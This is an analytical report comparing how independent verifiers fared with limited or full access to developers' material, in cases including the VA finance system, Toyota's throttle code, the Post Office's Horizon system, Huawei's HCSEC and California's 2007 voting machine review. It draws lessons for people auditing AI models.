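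A verifier can be well organised on paper even if nobody has checked what it receives. GAO's *Financial Management Systems* (2025) examined IV&V for the Department of Veterans Affairs' new finance system, a programme with an estimated lifetime cost of $8.6 billion. The auditors interviewed officials and compared the department's documents with ten elements of effective IV&V, which GAO had drawn from earlier audits and industry standards, including IEEE 1012.

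The programme met nine of the ten. It only partly met the tenth, which calls for risk-based criteria to decide which programmes, or which parts of them, should have IV&V. The verifier's team did use a risk guide to choose what to test within each release. But the department had decided to have IV&V on this programme mainly because it was a major modernisation effort, without any documented criteria. The other nine elements cover:

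- a process for using IV&V to improve the programme
- technical, managerial and financial independence
- reporting to oversight officials as well as managers
- a definition of the activities to examine
- criteria for judging each activity
- staff, money, tools and facilities
- a process for responding to findings
- the roles of everyone involved
- a way to judge whether the IV&V is effective

No element on this list requires the developer to hand anything over. An assessor could perhaps read such a requirement into the elements on facilities or roles, but a verifier in Hawaii's position could do well on the list without being able to open the test plans.

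GAO's detailed findings show that the verifier's main practical limit was money. After funding cuts, the team stopped assessing the system's hardware, its software and the transfer of old data. In November 2023 the team recommended further IV&V work, but the programme's leaders turned it down for lack of funds. The programme controlled the verifier's budget until July 2024, when the department moved the money after GAO asked about it.

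The team also had to work with incomplete records. For one set of releases, fewer than half of the user stories appeared in the matrix meant to link each requirement to its design and tests. The material supplied was partial, but access to every file the programme held would not have let the verifier trace the stories left out of the matrix, because nobody had recorded the links.

Even so, by November 2024 the programme had resolved 89 percent of the defects the team had reported since 2020, including 26 that the team rated critical or high in severity. It had also resolved 93 percent of the team's other findings and recommendations made since 2021. In April 2020 the figure for recommendations had been only 27 percent. These figures come from the verifier's own records, but GAO tested the data and judged them reliable. They show that a verifier with a reduced role could still be useful, although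 they don't include problems it missed in the work it had to drop.

### How much these audits can prove

Verifiers in all these programmes relied on material or equipment that somebody else controlled, and shortages occurred in state and federal systems, from benefits software to fighter aircraft. These cases are good evidence that dependence is common, but they can't reliably show how often supply fails, because auditors tend to examine large or troubled programmes and a verifier who gets everything on time has no reason to report it. The customer was also at fault in several cases. NASA kept the incomplete list, and Hawaii's officials approved documents before the verifier had seen them.

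The audits also document delays fairly well, since auditors can compare promised dates with actual ones. The effects of a delay are harder to measure. The Artemis team spent two years without remote access, but its engineers could still travel to the laboratory, so we don't know how many weeks of testing it lost.

None of these audits measures how many more defects a verifier would have found with earlier or fuller access. Even whether IV&V would have caught a particular fault can be hard to establish, as a case in the NASA audit of 2014 shows. In 2009 NASA identified the software for a communications satellite, TDRS-K, as a candidate for IV&V but had no money for it. The project's managers arranged extra checks by people who had not written the software but were not independent of the project's management or budget. After launch, the software let noise from a gyroscope interfere with the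 satellite's orbit operations, and ground controllers had to send up a correction. The IV&V programme had listed reaching orbit as a high-risk function and could have examined the software that controlled the gyroscope, but the inspector general would not say that it would have caught the fault. The effect of getting source code six months late is probably smaller than the effect of having no IV&V at all, and harder to detect.

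A proper test would need similar projects, with verifiers of similar skill and budget, that differed in how early or how fully the developer opened its files. Researchers would then count the defects each verifier found and those discovered later in service. Hawaii's verifier gained access partway through a project, but the state's experts resumed their testing in the same month, so a before-and-after comparison could not separate the two effects. NASA's funded and unfunded projects would make a larger sample, but they differ in whether they had a verifier at all, and NASA did not choose at random which projects to fund.

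The audits of government programmes support writing access and delivery dates into an AI auditor's agreement before work starts, because verifiers who had to ask later waited months and sometimes did not get what they asked for. The audits give much weaker support to the claim that seeing inside a system reveals more faults than testing it from outside. The F-35 pilots' testimony comes closest to supporting that claim, but the pilots lacked a working copy of the software to fly, and an AI auditor with only black-box access already has the equivalent of that.

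## Two investigations that rested on incomplete material: Toyota's throttle software and the Post Office's Horizon system

Two disputes bear more directly on whether extra access reveals more faults. One concerned the software that controls the throttle in Toyota cars, and the other Horizon, the accounting system of Britain's Post Office. In each, one party investigated the software with part of the relevant material, and a later party with more of it reached a different view. The later parties had other advantages too, including the power of a court, so access may not fully explain the difference.

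### NASA's four months with Toyota's code

Starting with the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with sensors, a motor and software. Drivers complained that some Toyotas had sped up on their own. In 2010 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, asked NASA whether weaknesses in the new system could cause this and, if so, whether it could realistically happen in ordinary use. NASA published its findings in *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011).

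NASA's software team worked from mid-April to mid-August 2010, mainly on the more than 280,000 lines of engine control code in the four-cylinder 2005 Camry. The team worked in two offices that Toyota controlled, one near the company's American headquarters and the other at a law firm in San Jose. The engineers agreed not to take source code or design documents away. Toyota supplied the computers, so the team encrypted its own tools and interim results.

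NASA described getting a lot of help within those limits. Its engineers held scheduled meetings with Toyota throughout each day and submitted more than 100 requests for information. Toyota flew in specialists to answer them, and engineers from Denso, the supplier that wrote the detailed code, were also available.

The team searched the code with several automated tools, built working models of the throttle functions, and checked the models against simulators and real cars. It reported that, with the tools it used, "software defects that unilaterally cause a UA [unintended acceleration] were not found". NASA judged that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had described. But it warned that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing could show that such complex software was free of errors.

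This caution largely disappeared when the government announced the result in February 2011. Koopman (2014) quotes the transport secretary, Ray LaHood, as saying that "the verdict is in" and that there was no electronic cause. Elsewhere in its announcement, the U.S. Department of Transportation wrote more carefully that the two agencies had "identified" no electronic cause. Lexus Enthusiast (2011) reported that Toyota welcomed the findings. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a group critical of Toyota, complained that the regulator had made it extremely difficult for outside experts to work out how the agencies reached their conclusions.

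The software appendix records several gaps. One tool measured how long each function took to run, but Toyota treated its processor's exact details as a trade secret, so NASA used a model of a similar one. This gap probably made little difference, because NASA allowed for a 20 percent error and every function it could measure used less than a tenth of the time available.

Time was a bigger problem. The software kept 9,273 pieces of data where any part of the program could change them, and two parts changing the same item at the wrong moment could corrupt it. Toyota told NASA it had checked them all by hand. NASA estimated that such a check could take 17 to 34 weeks, at least as long as its whole software study, so in practice it had to accept Toyota's word. The team did not start building a version of the full main-chip program that it could run on its own computers until mid-July, and it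 had only intermediate results when the study ended.

### Barr's eighteen months with the code

In September 2007 a 2005 Camry left an Oklahoma freeway, sped down the exit ramp and crashed. The 76-year-old driver, Jean Bookout, was badly hurt and her passenger died. The case, *Bookout v. Toyota*, went to trial in October 2013. The plaintiffs' main software witness was Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in embedded software, the kind built into machines such as cars and pacemakers.

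In *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for that testimony, Barr described about 18 months of reviewing the code in a secure room in Maryland. The team included three other engineers from Barr's firm. It had the throttle code for several models from roughly 2002 to 2010 and built on NASA's work.

The main chip ran 24 small programs, or tasks, all meant to keep running. One of them, which Barr called Task X, calculated how far to open the throttle. It also contained all five safety modes that NASA had described. Barr testified that a change to a single bit in memory could stop this task without stopping the others. A separate task would then hold the throttle at the last angle it had received. The pedal would have no effect, and the safety modes would have stopped too.

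In one vehicle test that Barr presented, Task X stopped while the cruise control was set to 68 mph. The car passed 90 mph, and no safety mode acted for 30 seconds. If the driver was already braking, even lightly, when the task stopped, the remaining protection acted only after the driver took their foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in an emergency.

The testers apparently caused these failures on purpose. Ladkin (2013) tentatively read the trial transcript that way in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Such a test can show what happens when a task stops, but not how often tasks stop on the road.

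### Whether NASA had correct and complete information

Barr told the jury that NASA had been misinformed about the car's memory and had never received the code for a second chip. The second claim is better supported.

Error-correcting memory repairs one changed bit and detects two. NASA stated that the memory of both chips had this protection, and cited it when rejecting a theory that cosmic rays were disturbing the electronics. Barr testified that the main chip's memory had no such protection and that NASA "was told" it did. NASA gave no source for the statement in its discussion of the memory. Koopman, citing the trial transcript, writes only that Toyota "apparently" told NASA the protection was there. Like Barr, Koopman testified for the plaintiffs, so his account isn't independent confirmation.

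NASA therefore relied on protection that, if Barr is right, didn't exist. The public evidence doesn't establish who told NASA it existed, or whether anyone meant to mislead NASA. Source code alone might not have exposed the mistake, because this kind of protection is part of the hardware. NASA would have needed to check the chip's specification or flip a bit and see what happened.

The second chip monitored the main one and could cut power to the throttle motor. NASA wrote that its team had "unrestricted access" to the design and source code, and described the monitor chip's functions in some detail. But NASA tried to build the full program only for the main chip, and Koopman notes that its published analysis covers only that chip's software. Barr testified that NASA never received the monitor chip's source code.

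Testimony from a Toyota witness named Ishii helps explain why. Ishii said in a May 2012 deposition that Toyota did not receive this code from its supplier and did not review the software's design. Toyota could therefore have handed over every file it had and still left out the code for the last safeguard against a runaway throttle. Barr's team did review Denso's code for the chip, and concluded that the chip's checks were useless once Task X had stopped, because they had no information about what the driver wanted.

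### What remains disputed about the crashes

The jury found for the plaintiffs and awarded $1.5 million in compensation to each victim, according to Barr's own account in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). Toyota then settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

Toyota argued that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. Barr told the court that this had not happened, according to the Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013). Ishii accepted that the software had bugs, as all software does, but said the issue was whether any of them was important. Toyota's expert argued that the system had several layers of protection. Two months before the Oklahoma trial, Bronstad's *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug* (2013) reported that Toyota had asked the court in a related federal case to exclude Barr's report.

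Barr was a paid expert for one side, and outsiders have had little chance to check his work. His expert report, about 800 pages long, is confidential. Ladkin noted that Barr's testimony had become public but nothing from Toyota's experts had, and called this an example of "the power of selective release". The claim that Toyota's expert had offered no rebuttal on ten subjects also comes from Barr's own slides.

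Barr also did not claim to have found the exact defect behind the crash. Restarting the car clears any trace of a stopped task, so he argued by elimination. Inspectors had found no mechanical fault, photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, and the passenger had described an alert driver using the brakes. The plaintiffs' lawyer told Safety Research & Strategies (2013) that skid marks showed the driver was braking. On that basis, Barr thought an undetected failure of Task X was more likely than not.

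One engineer on Ladkin's mailing list was unconvinced and wrote that the car's crash recorder showed the driver pressing the accelerator rather than the brake. Ladkin asked for a source. The claim is doubtful because NASA noted that the recorder in the 2005 Camry does not collect data from before a crash.

Complaint records are better evidence against software as a common cause. NASA found no consistent rise in complaints across Toyota's models when they switched to the electronic throttle, but it did find a rise when unintended acceleration was in the news. It also could not reproduce the problem in six cars whose owners had complained. A rare fault could still exist, because drivers of all makes reported about one unintended acceleration per 100,000 vehicles a year, and a software failure that caused a small share of those might not show up in the totals. Barr gave good reasons to think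 that the software could fail dangerously, but no one has proved that it did so in any particular crash.

### What Second Sight could not get from the Post Office

Horizon records sales and cash in British post office branches. ICL, a computer company that Fujitsu owned and later absorbed, began installing it in 1999. Most branches belong to subpostmasters, who are self-employed and had to repay any shortfall that Horizon showed. Between 1999 and 2015 the state-owned Post Office prosecuted about 700 people, and many of these prosecutions were based largely on Horizon's figures.

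In 2012, after pressure from members of Parliament led by James Arbuthnot, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, to investigate. The firm lacked financial independence as IEEE 1012 defines it, because the organisation it was investigating paid its fees and could dismiss it.

Second Sight concluded in its *Interim Report* (2013) that it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with the software. Like NASA's conclusion, this was narrower than it sounded. The report also made public two defects, affecting 76 branches, that the Post Office had disclosed to the investigators. Within days a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, had known of defects and left them out of statements for criminal trials. The investigation had turned up something important despite its limited access, but the Post Office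 did not share Clarke's advice with Second Sight.

The investigators saw some prosecution files early on, but the Post Office later refused to provide the complete legal files. Ian Henderson of Second Sight complained about this to a parliamentary committee in February 2015. In the second part of its *Briefing Report* (2015), the firm also reported difficulty getting detailed records of the Post Office's suspense accounts, which hold money that it cannot match to a transaction. Those records might have shown whether money missing from a branch had ended up with the Post Office.

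Second Sight also asked for the 2008 emails of a few Post Office employees who worked at Fujitsu's site in Bracknell. Michael Rudkin, a subpostmaster, had visited the site that August and said a Fujitsu employee had shown him how to change a branch's figures remotely. If that was possible, a subpostmaster might not have caused a shortfall at their branch. The Post Office denied it, and Second Sight could not test the denial because it never got the full set of emails.

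By then the Post Office had reason to doubt its position. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, had warned in 2011 about weak controls on Fujitsu staff with privileged access to the system. In 2014 the consultancy Deloitte told the Post Office that people with the right database privileges could alter or delete branch data. The Post Office did not give Deloitte's work to Second Sight, and in 2015 it still said publicly that neither it nor Fujitsu could edit transactions once a branch had recorded them.

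In March 2015 the Post Office gave Second Sight notice that it was ending the contract. The firm's last report was more critical than its first, concluding that Horizon could in some circumstances be systemically flawed from the user's point of view. Second Sight reached that conclusion without most of the material it wanted, but it couldn't determine how many faults there were or settle the question of remote access.

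### What the court and the inquiry found

In 2016 a group that grew to about 550 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, sued the Post Office. That July the Post Office's solicitors acknowledged in a letter that a small number of Fujitsu administrators could edit the data. The claimants also sought the Known Error Log, in which Fujitsu's support staff described faults and how to deal with them. The Post Office resisted at first, arguing in part that the log belonged to Fujitsu. The court's experts eventually had thousands of its entries and many more records of individual incidents. But after the hearings ended in 2019, it emerged that Fujitsu still had earlier versions of entries, and the Post Office had to disclose thousands more.

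In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser held in *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6)* that the first version of Horizon, which branches used until 2010, was "not remotely robust". Its replacement was better but still had a significant number of faults in its early years. Both versions had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. Fujitsu staff could add, change or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and in the first version they could make an entry look as if the branch had made it.

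A public inquiry under a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams, has since taken evidence from Post Office and Fujitsu staff and published many of their internal documents. The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, deals mainly with the harm done and with compensation. Williams concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the first version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still maintained the fiction that Horizon's data was always accurate. Williams also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

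### How far access explains the different conclusions

NASA already had the material behind several of Barr's main findings.

| What Barr reported | What NASA had | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The main chip's memory had no error correction | A belief that it did | Wrong information |
| The monitor chip could not detect the failure of Task X | A description of the chip, but apparently not its code | Missing code |
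| The software kept no backup copy of the target throttle angle | The code | Time or attention |
| The watchdog missed most stopped tasks | The code | Time or attention |
| The stack was up to 94% full, before counting recursion | The code, and Toyota's figure of 41% | Toyota's figure and lack of time |

The watchdog is a timer that restarts the chip unless the software resets it regularly. NASA wrote that the lowest-priority task reset this timer, so a serious overload would trigger a restart. Barr testified that a clock-driven routine reset it and could keep running after most of the tasks had stopped. Their accounts seem to conflict, though both had the source code. If Barr was right, NASA misunderstood one of the main safeguards even with that access.

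The stack is the memory a program uses to keep track of unfinished work, and an overflow can overwrite other data. Toyota's figure for stack use came from a tool that could not handle recursion, where a routine calls itself. NASA knew this and noted that an overflow was possible. According to Barr, the figure also left out about 350 functions and the memory the operating system needed to switch between tasks. NASA could in principle have found these omissions in the code, but its team had four months, while Barr's had 18.

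NASA's team list includes about eight software specialists, so a shortage of time is a more likely explanation than a shortage of people. Barr also had NASA's published work as a guide to where the weak points might be.

NASA and Barr also had to meet different standards. NASA was looking for a defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself, and for evidence that this had happened in real cars. Barr had to persuade a jury that a software failure was more likely than not, and he was working for the side that wanted that answer. Their conclusions therefore conflict less than they seem to, because NASA had not ruled out the possibility that Barr argued for.

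Access still helps explain what Barr found. NASA had identified two ways the electronics could cause the problem, and one of them, an undetected malfunction of the main chip, was close to what Barr later described. NASA dismissed that possibility partly on the basis of memory protection that apparently didn't exist and a monitor chip whose code it apparently hadn't read. Correct information about both would have given NASA a reason to investigate further, though it might still have lacked the time.

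Second Sight investigated Horizon for almost three years, roughly as long as the litigation lasted, so time is a poor explanation. Money is a better explanation, because the claimants' legal and funding costs came to about £46 million, far more than a small accounting firm could afford. But much of that money went on forcing the Post Office to disclose records that it could have given Second Sight at little cost.

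The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, had an adversarial role, but so did Robert Worden, who appeared for the Post Office. Worden thought Horizon was robust, and Coyne disagreed. Yet after examining the same records, they agreed that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. Since the Post Office's own expert accepted this finding, access to the records probably explains it better than motive does.

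The court based its findings on testimony as well as documents. Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support team, said that colleagues had changed branch data remotely, and Fujitsu's witnesses then corrected parts of their own evidence. A voluntary audit with complete files but no power to question people under oath might have uncovered less.

The most useful material also differed between the two cases. In the Toyota case it was source code and facts about the hardware. In the Horizon litigation the experts worked mainly from error logs and incident records, a form of outside-the-box access. Such records can be quicker to use than source code because the developer's staff have already done much of the fault-finding. An AI auditor who could get only one might reasonably choose a company's incident records over its model weights.

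In both cases, an unchecked developer statement did more damage than an open refusal. Second Sight could list the files it had requested but not received, and readers could allow for the gaps. NASA presented the memory protection as an established fact, so readers of its report could not tell that it might need checking. An auditor can reduce this risk by recording who supplied each important claim and testing the few that would change the conclusion if false. NASA, for example, might have asked Toyota to change one bit of memory and show that the chip corrected it.

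## Two reviews that had the source code: Huawei equipment in Britain and voting machines in California

The investigators of Toyota's throttle and Horizon had to work with whatever material they could get. In two other cases, the reviewers had the source code from early on, or believed they did. In Britain, a permanent laboratory examined network equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In California, university researchers spent several weeks in 2007 examining voting machines that had already passed federal certification.

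### A laboratory on Huawei's payroll

Huawei began supplying equipment for BT's network in 2005, and other British phone and internet operators later bought its equipment too. The government worried that China could use weaknesses in the equipment to intercept or disrupt traffic. In November 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Oxfordshire under an agreement with the government. The centre's staff look for weaknesses in Huawei's code and equipment and report them to the operators, the government and Huawei.

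Huawei paid for the centre and employed everyone in it, so the centre had no financial independence as IEEE 1012 defines it. The staff had British security clearance, and the director in 2013 was a former deputy director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee admitted in *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013) that it had assumed GCHQ ran the centre. The committee called the arrangement "self-policing" and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff.

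The government refused, accepting less independence in exchange for more access. The National Security Adviser's review, the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), concluded that leaving the staff as Huawei employees was the best way to keep complete access to the company's products, code and engineers. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have made it harder to share the suppliers' code with outsiders. GCHQ had also told the committee that the staff could use Huawei's internal database of defects, which the company almost never opened to third parties.

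To compensate, it created an Oversight Board in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, chairs the Board. A Huawei executive is deputy chair, and the other members include officials and operators. The Board agreed its reports unanimously, so Huawei's representatives accepted the criticisms in them.

Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and, unlike most auditors of American programmes, counted late deliveries. According to the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), Huawei was late with five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests in 2019, and one of the late software deliveries delayed a review. In 2020 Huawei was late with six of nine hardware requests, though according to the Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) this did not affect the centre's work.

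### Seventy copies of one library

With 38 staff, the centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the operators. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and weak cryptography. The Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) gives the most detail on a comparison of two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, which connects phones to the network by radio. Huawei had meant the later version to include all its recent improvements.

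The centre looked at how each version used OpenSSL, a free library of code that encrypts network traffic. OpenSSL's maintainers publish fixes when someone finds a flaw, and a company has to apply each fix to every copy it uses.

| OpenSSL code in the base station | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, from 4 releases | 6, from 2 releases |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 releases | 17, from 3 releases |
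| Small fragments | From 10 releases | From the same 10 releases |

This was a big improvement, but the later version still seemed to contain code with 10 publicly documented vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

The centre also checked how the software copied data in memory. Some standard functions copy data without checking that it fits in the space available, which can let an attacker overwrite other parts of memory. Huawei's own rules prohibited these functions in favour of safer versions. On one circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, unsafe versions made up about 11 percent of the direct calls to memory-copying functions, 22 percent for text-copying functions and 9 percent for text-formatting functions.

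The centre counted these calls in the compiled program, and the source code helped to explain them. Huawei's programmers had written definitions that gave an unsafe function a safe-sounding name. A reviewer reading the line that copied the data would have seen what looked like a call to a safe function, but the compiler put in the unsafe one. The NCSC suspected that some developers were "actively working to hide bad coding practice". The source code would therefore have misled a reviewer who did not also read the definitions or examine the compiled program.

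Huawei's account of its procedures was misleading too. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, the company described how it managed software from outside suppliers and presented evidence that its staff followed the process. The NCSC then chose OpenSSL as a test case, and engineers searched Huawei's live development database. They found that products could use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including unsupported ones with known flaws. The check took little effort, and it worked because the NCSC picked the example and saw the working records instead of relying on a presentation.

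Another problem was that many of the circuit boards ran an old operating system bought from another company. A flaw in any one process could let an attacker take over everything running alongside it. Mainstream support for the system ended in 2020. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 percent of the affected boards. They dealt with another 35 percent in 2020, and 23 percent reached the end of their supported life, leaving 25 percent still to fix.

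The number of vulnerabilities the centre reported rose significantly in 2019. The NCSC attributed this to the centre's growing skill and to a few badly written components, not to worse products. That is plausible because the centre had improved its scanning tools. It also means that a low count in an earlier year is weak evidence of how many faults the code contained. GCHQ had told the parliamentary committee in 2008 that nobody could read more than a million lines of code and be sure of finding everything.

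The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, went further and presented the 2019 report as confirmation that the equipment had no backdoors, meaning hidden ways in (Huawei, 2019). But the NCSC's judgment covered only the defects that the centre had found, and the centre could not yet be sure that it was reading the right code.

### How a build match works

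Network equipment does not run source code. A program called a compiler first translates the source into a *binary*, a file of instructions for the processor. To establish a build match, a verifier has to connect the source it read to the binary in service:

1. The developer hands over all the source code for one release, including code from its suppliers.
2. It also hands over the build environment: the compiler and other tools, in the right versions, with their settings and the scripts that run them.
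3. The verifier compiles the source on its own clean computers.
4. It compares the result with the developer's official release. The two files may differ harmlessly, for example because the compiler stamps the date into each, but the verifier has to explain every difference.
5. It compares the official release with the program installed in the field.

Reproducible Builds (2017), a project among free-software developers, gives two reasons for doing this. A malicious person may have compiled the program, or someone may have tampered with the compiler. If an intruder on the developer's build computer adds a secret password during compilation, a reviewer could read every line of the source code and find nothing, but the rebuilt program would not match the developer's. If the compiler itself inserts the password, a verifier who uses the developer's copy of the compiler will reproduce the sabotage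 and the two programs will match, so the verifier needs a compiler from somewhere else.

A match lets the verifier apply its findings about the source code to the equipment in use, but it is not evidence that the code is good.

Part of this is easier for an AI model. Its weights don't need compiling, so an auditor can directly compare the weights it examined with those on the company's servers. But the auditor would also have to check the filters and instructions around the model. To prove that the weights came from the training code and data it had read, it would have to repeat the training, which would be far more expensive than compiling a program.

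### Six years with incomplete code

The centre first tried to match a Huawei product in 2011 and failed. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. In December 2016, Huawei promised to send the full code and build environments. It finished resending the code in 2017, three months early, and every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

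The centre had apparently been reviewing partial deliveries for about six years. Midway through this period, the National Security Adviser's review judged that Huawei's cooperation "appeared exemplary" and that the company supplied software without delay. Trying to build the program is one of the better tests of whether a delivery is complete, because a compiler usually stops when a file it needs is missing, while someone reading the source code may not notice.

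Huawei could not reliably rebuild its own products, so having all the code did not solve the problem. The NCSC and the centre asked the company to analyse four products as a pilot. By the time of the *Annual Report 2018* (2018), Huawei and the centre could repeatedly rebuild one of them, a piece of broadband equipment. British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software their networks did not have.

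The centre found several causes. Huawei's build computers still held leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its tools were out of date and could produce a different binary each time from the same source. Components with the same version number had different contents. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings, but the later work confirmed them.

By the end of 2019 the centre had verified matches for eight product builds, and in 2020 Huawei again supplied eight that met the standard. Huawei also promised that, from December 2020, every official release sold to British operators would meet it. This was progress, but it came from a special project for Britain rather than Huawei's normal build process, so the NCSC doubted it would last. The centre also had many builds to match. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of the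 same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one.

The lack of a match between source code and binary weakened the centre's favourable findings more than its critical ones. An unsafe function found in the binary was a fault whatever the source code looked like. But the centre could not use a clean section of source code to assure operators that their equipment was free of such faults, because the equipment might have been running different code.

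### Why the assurance stayed limited

The Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) still gave assurance that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been sufficiently reduced. From 2018 the board offered only limited assurance. Its reasons included the old operating system and the lack of a link between the source code and the running program.

By 2019 the main problem was Huawei's engineering as a whole. The Board had asked for a plan to repair one product, the 4G base station. In October 2018 Huawei sent a document that mostly described how its processes were supposed to work. It got another four weeks but made no substantive progress. Huawei also promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the NCSC saw only a proposed budget without a detailed plan. The eight verified matches did not change the Board's overall judgment in 2020 because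 the match was not the main problem by then.

The NCSC argued that finding these defects showed the system was working. It had helped design the system, so it was not a neutral judge, but it had a point. Operators could fix faults they knew about, and the NCSC thought even limited assurance was possible only because the centre understood the equipment so well. The NCSC expected similar faults in products the centre had not examined.

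The last published report, from June 2021, found no overall improvement in quality during 2020, although Huawei had fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported that year. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* attributes the lack of published reports since then to a decision by Nadine Dorries, the culture secretary at the time. It is unclear whether the Board still writes the reports.

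### Seven weeks with California's voting machines

In 2007, California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, ordered a "top-to-bottom" review of the voting systems she was responsible for approving. The University of California examined one system each from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. All three had federal certification and state approval. The California Secretary of State (2007) wanted the reviewers to include both specialists in voting technology and security experts who might never have worked on it, so that some would take a fresh look.

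In *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, David Wagner of Berkeley describes how the university divided the work among 42 researchers. He led the groups that read the source code and the documents. Matt Bishop of Davis led the "red teams", which tried to break into the machines, and a group that tested whether disabled voters could use them.

The California reviewers had very little time. The review began on 31 May, according to the digital-rights group EFF, and the report on Sequoia's code is dated 20 July. The red teams had even less time. Schneier, in *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, quotes Bishop complaining that time was the study's major problem. Some documents reached the red teams only on 13 July, too late to be useful, and the teams never received some software that would have helped.

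The reviewers still found serious faults in every system. Sherr, Stegers and Yee (2007) reported significant security weaknesses throughout Sequoia's code, and the source code groups also found deep-rooted problems in the other two products. Bishop (2007) concluded in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that an attacker could compromise all three.

The Brad Blog's *Report from Public Hearing on Debra Bowen's 'Top-To-Bottom Review' of Voting Systems* records the accessibility group's finding that none of the systems met the federal accessibility standards that the law required. Discovering that a blind voter can't use a machine doesn't require source code, so certification had missed some faults that were visible from outside. Lack of access therefore can't fully explain why certification missed faults. The certifiers' skill, their effort or the standard they applied must have mattered too.

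### Reading the code and breaking in

The red teams and the source code groups reached similar verdicts from different kinds of evidence. A successful break-in proves that an attacker can use a weakness, but it doesn't show how many similar weaknesses there are or whether the same attack would work on other machines. The Sequoia code reviewers found that secret cryptographic keys were written permanently into the software and were apparently the same in machines sent to different places. Someone who extracted the keys from one machine could use them against others. A red team with one machine might have found its keys, but it would have had trouble showing that machines in other counties used the same ones.

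California did not design its review to test the effect of access, so we can't tell from it how much the source code added. The red teams had the physical machines, which is more than black-box access usually allows. They would probably have found enough to worry the state even without the source code.

The manufacturers objected that the red teams' tests were unrealistic. Bishop's teams did not account for any protective procedures that the manufacturers, the state or the counties might have adopted. In a real election, officials can lock machines away, seal them and watch who touches them, and an attacker may get only a few minutes alone with one.

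Matt Blaze had worked on the source code review. In *California voting systems code review now released*, and in comments that Schneier quotes, he argued that the red teams had succeeded because the machines' built-in security did not work properly, not because they had cheated. He said anyone could now see this from the code analysis. He also thought that protecting the machines in a real election would be very hard.

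This is a good answer to the suggestion that the weaknesses appeared only because of how the tests were run. It is a weaker answer on the likelihood of a real attack, because the review did not measure how often an attacker could get past real seals and poll workers, or look for tampering in past elections. But the manufacturers' argument depends on counties having the right procedures, and counties can hardly design procedures around weaknesses that nobody has told them about.

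### Refusing approval

On 3 August 2007, Bowen withdrew approval of all three systems and reapproved them with conditions. For Diebold and Sequoia, she generally allowed only one electronic voting machine per polling place. Hart had less strict auditing requirements and no limit on how many machines counties could use. These conditions were election procedures, so the state partly accepted the manufacturers' view that procedures matter.

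A fourth manufacturer, ES&S, whose InkaVote Plus system served all of Los Angeles County, had not supplied its code in time for the university's review. A reader's summary in Slashdot's *California to Start Review of Voting Machines* reported that companies had until 1 July to submit code and documents or face restrictions, including loss of approval. The California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review* page lists the withdrawal of approval from InkaVote Plus on 3 August, the same day as the other decisions.

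ES&S later handed over the material it had withheld. A different group of testers, from a private consultancy, then found the system vulnerable to hacking and fraud, according to Friedman's *Testers for CA Secretary of State Finds LA County's ES&S E-Voting System*. The state published their reports on the source code review and red team testing on 2 October, held a hearing in November and gave conditional approval on 2 January 2008.

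It is unclear from the dates whether ES&S gave in because it might lose approval or because it already had. Either way, the state got source code from an unwilling company without buying it or owning any rights in it. The Pentagon's contracting officer in the engine example had no such power, because the company could refuse and still keep its contract.

Bowen could keep ES&S out until it produced the code, but after that she had to weigh the system's faults against the difficulty of replacing a whole county's equipment in a few weeks. California was due to hold its presidential primary on 5 February 2008, and Los Angeles needed voting equipment. The state approved the system about a month before the primary, despite the findings.

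The British centre had a weaker position. In 2013 operators could choose whether to use it, and two of the five that bought Huawei equipment did not. The government had a legal power to intervene, but its lawyers expected that using it would lead to a court challenge and compensation payments. In 2010 GCHQ first demanded that Huawei control its software versions properly, and the NCSC was still reporting problems ten years later. The comparison with ES&S is rough, because rebuilding a company's engineering is a much bigger job than handing over files. But Huawei could fall short of the Board's expectations year after year and still sell in Britain.

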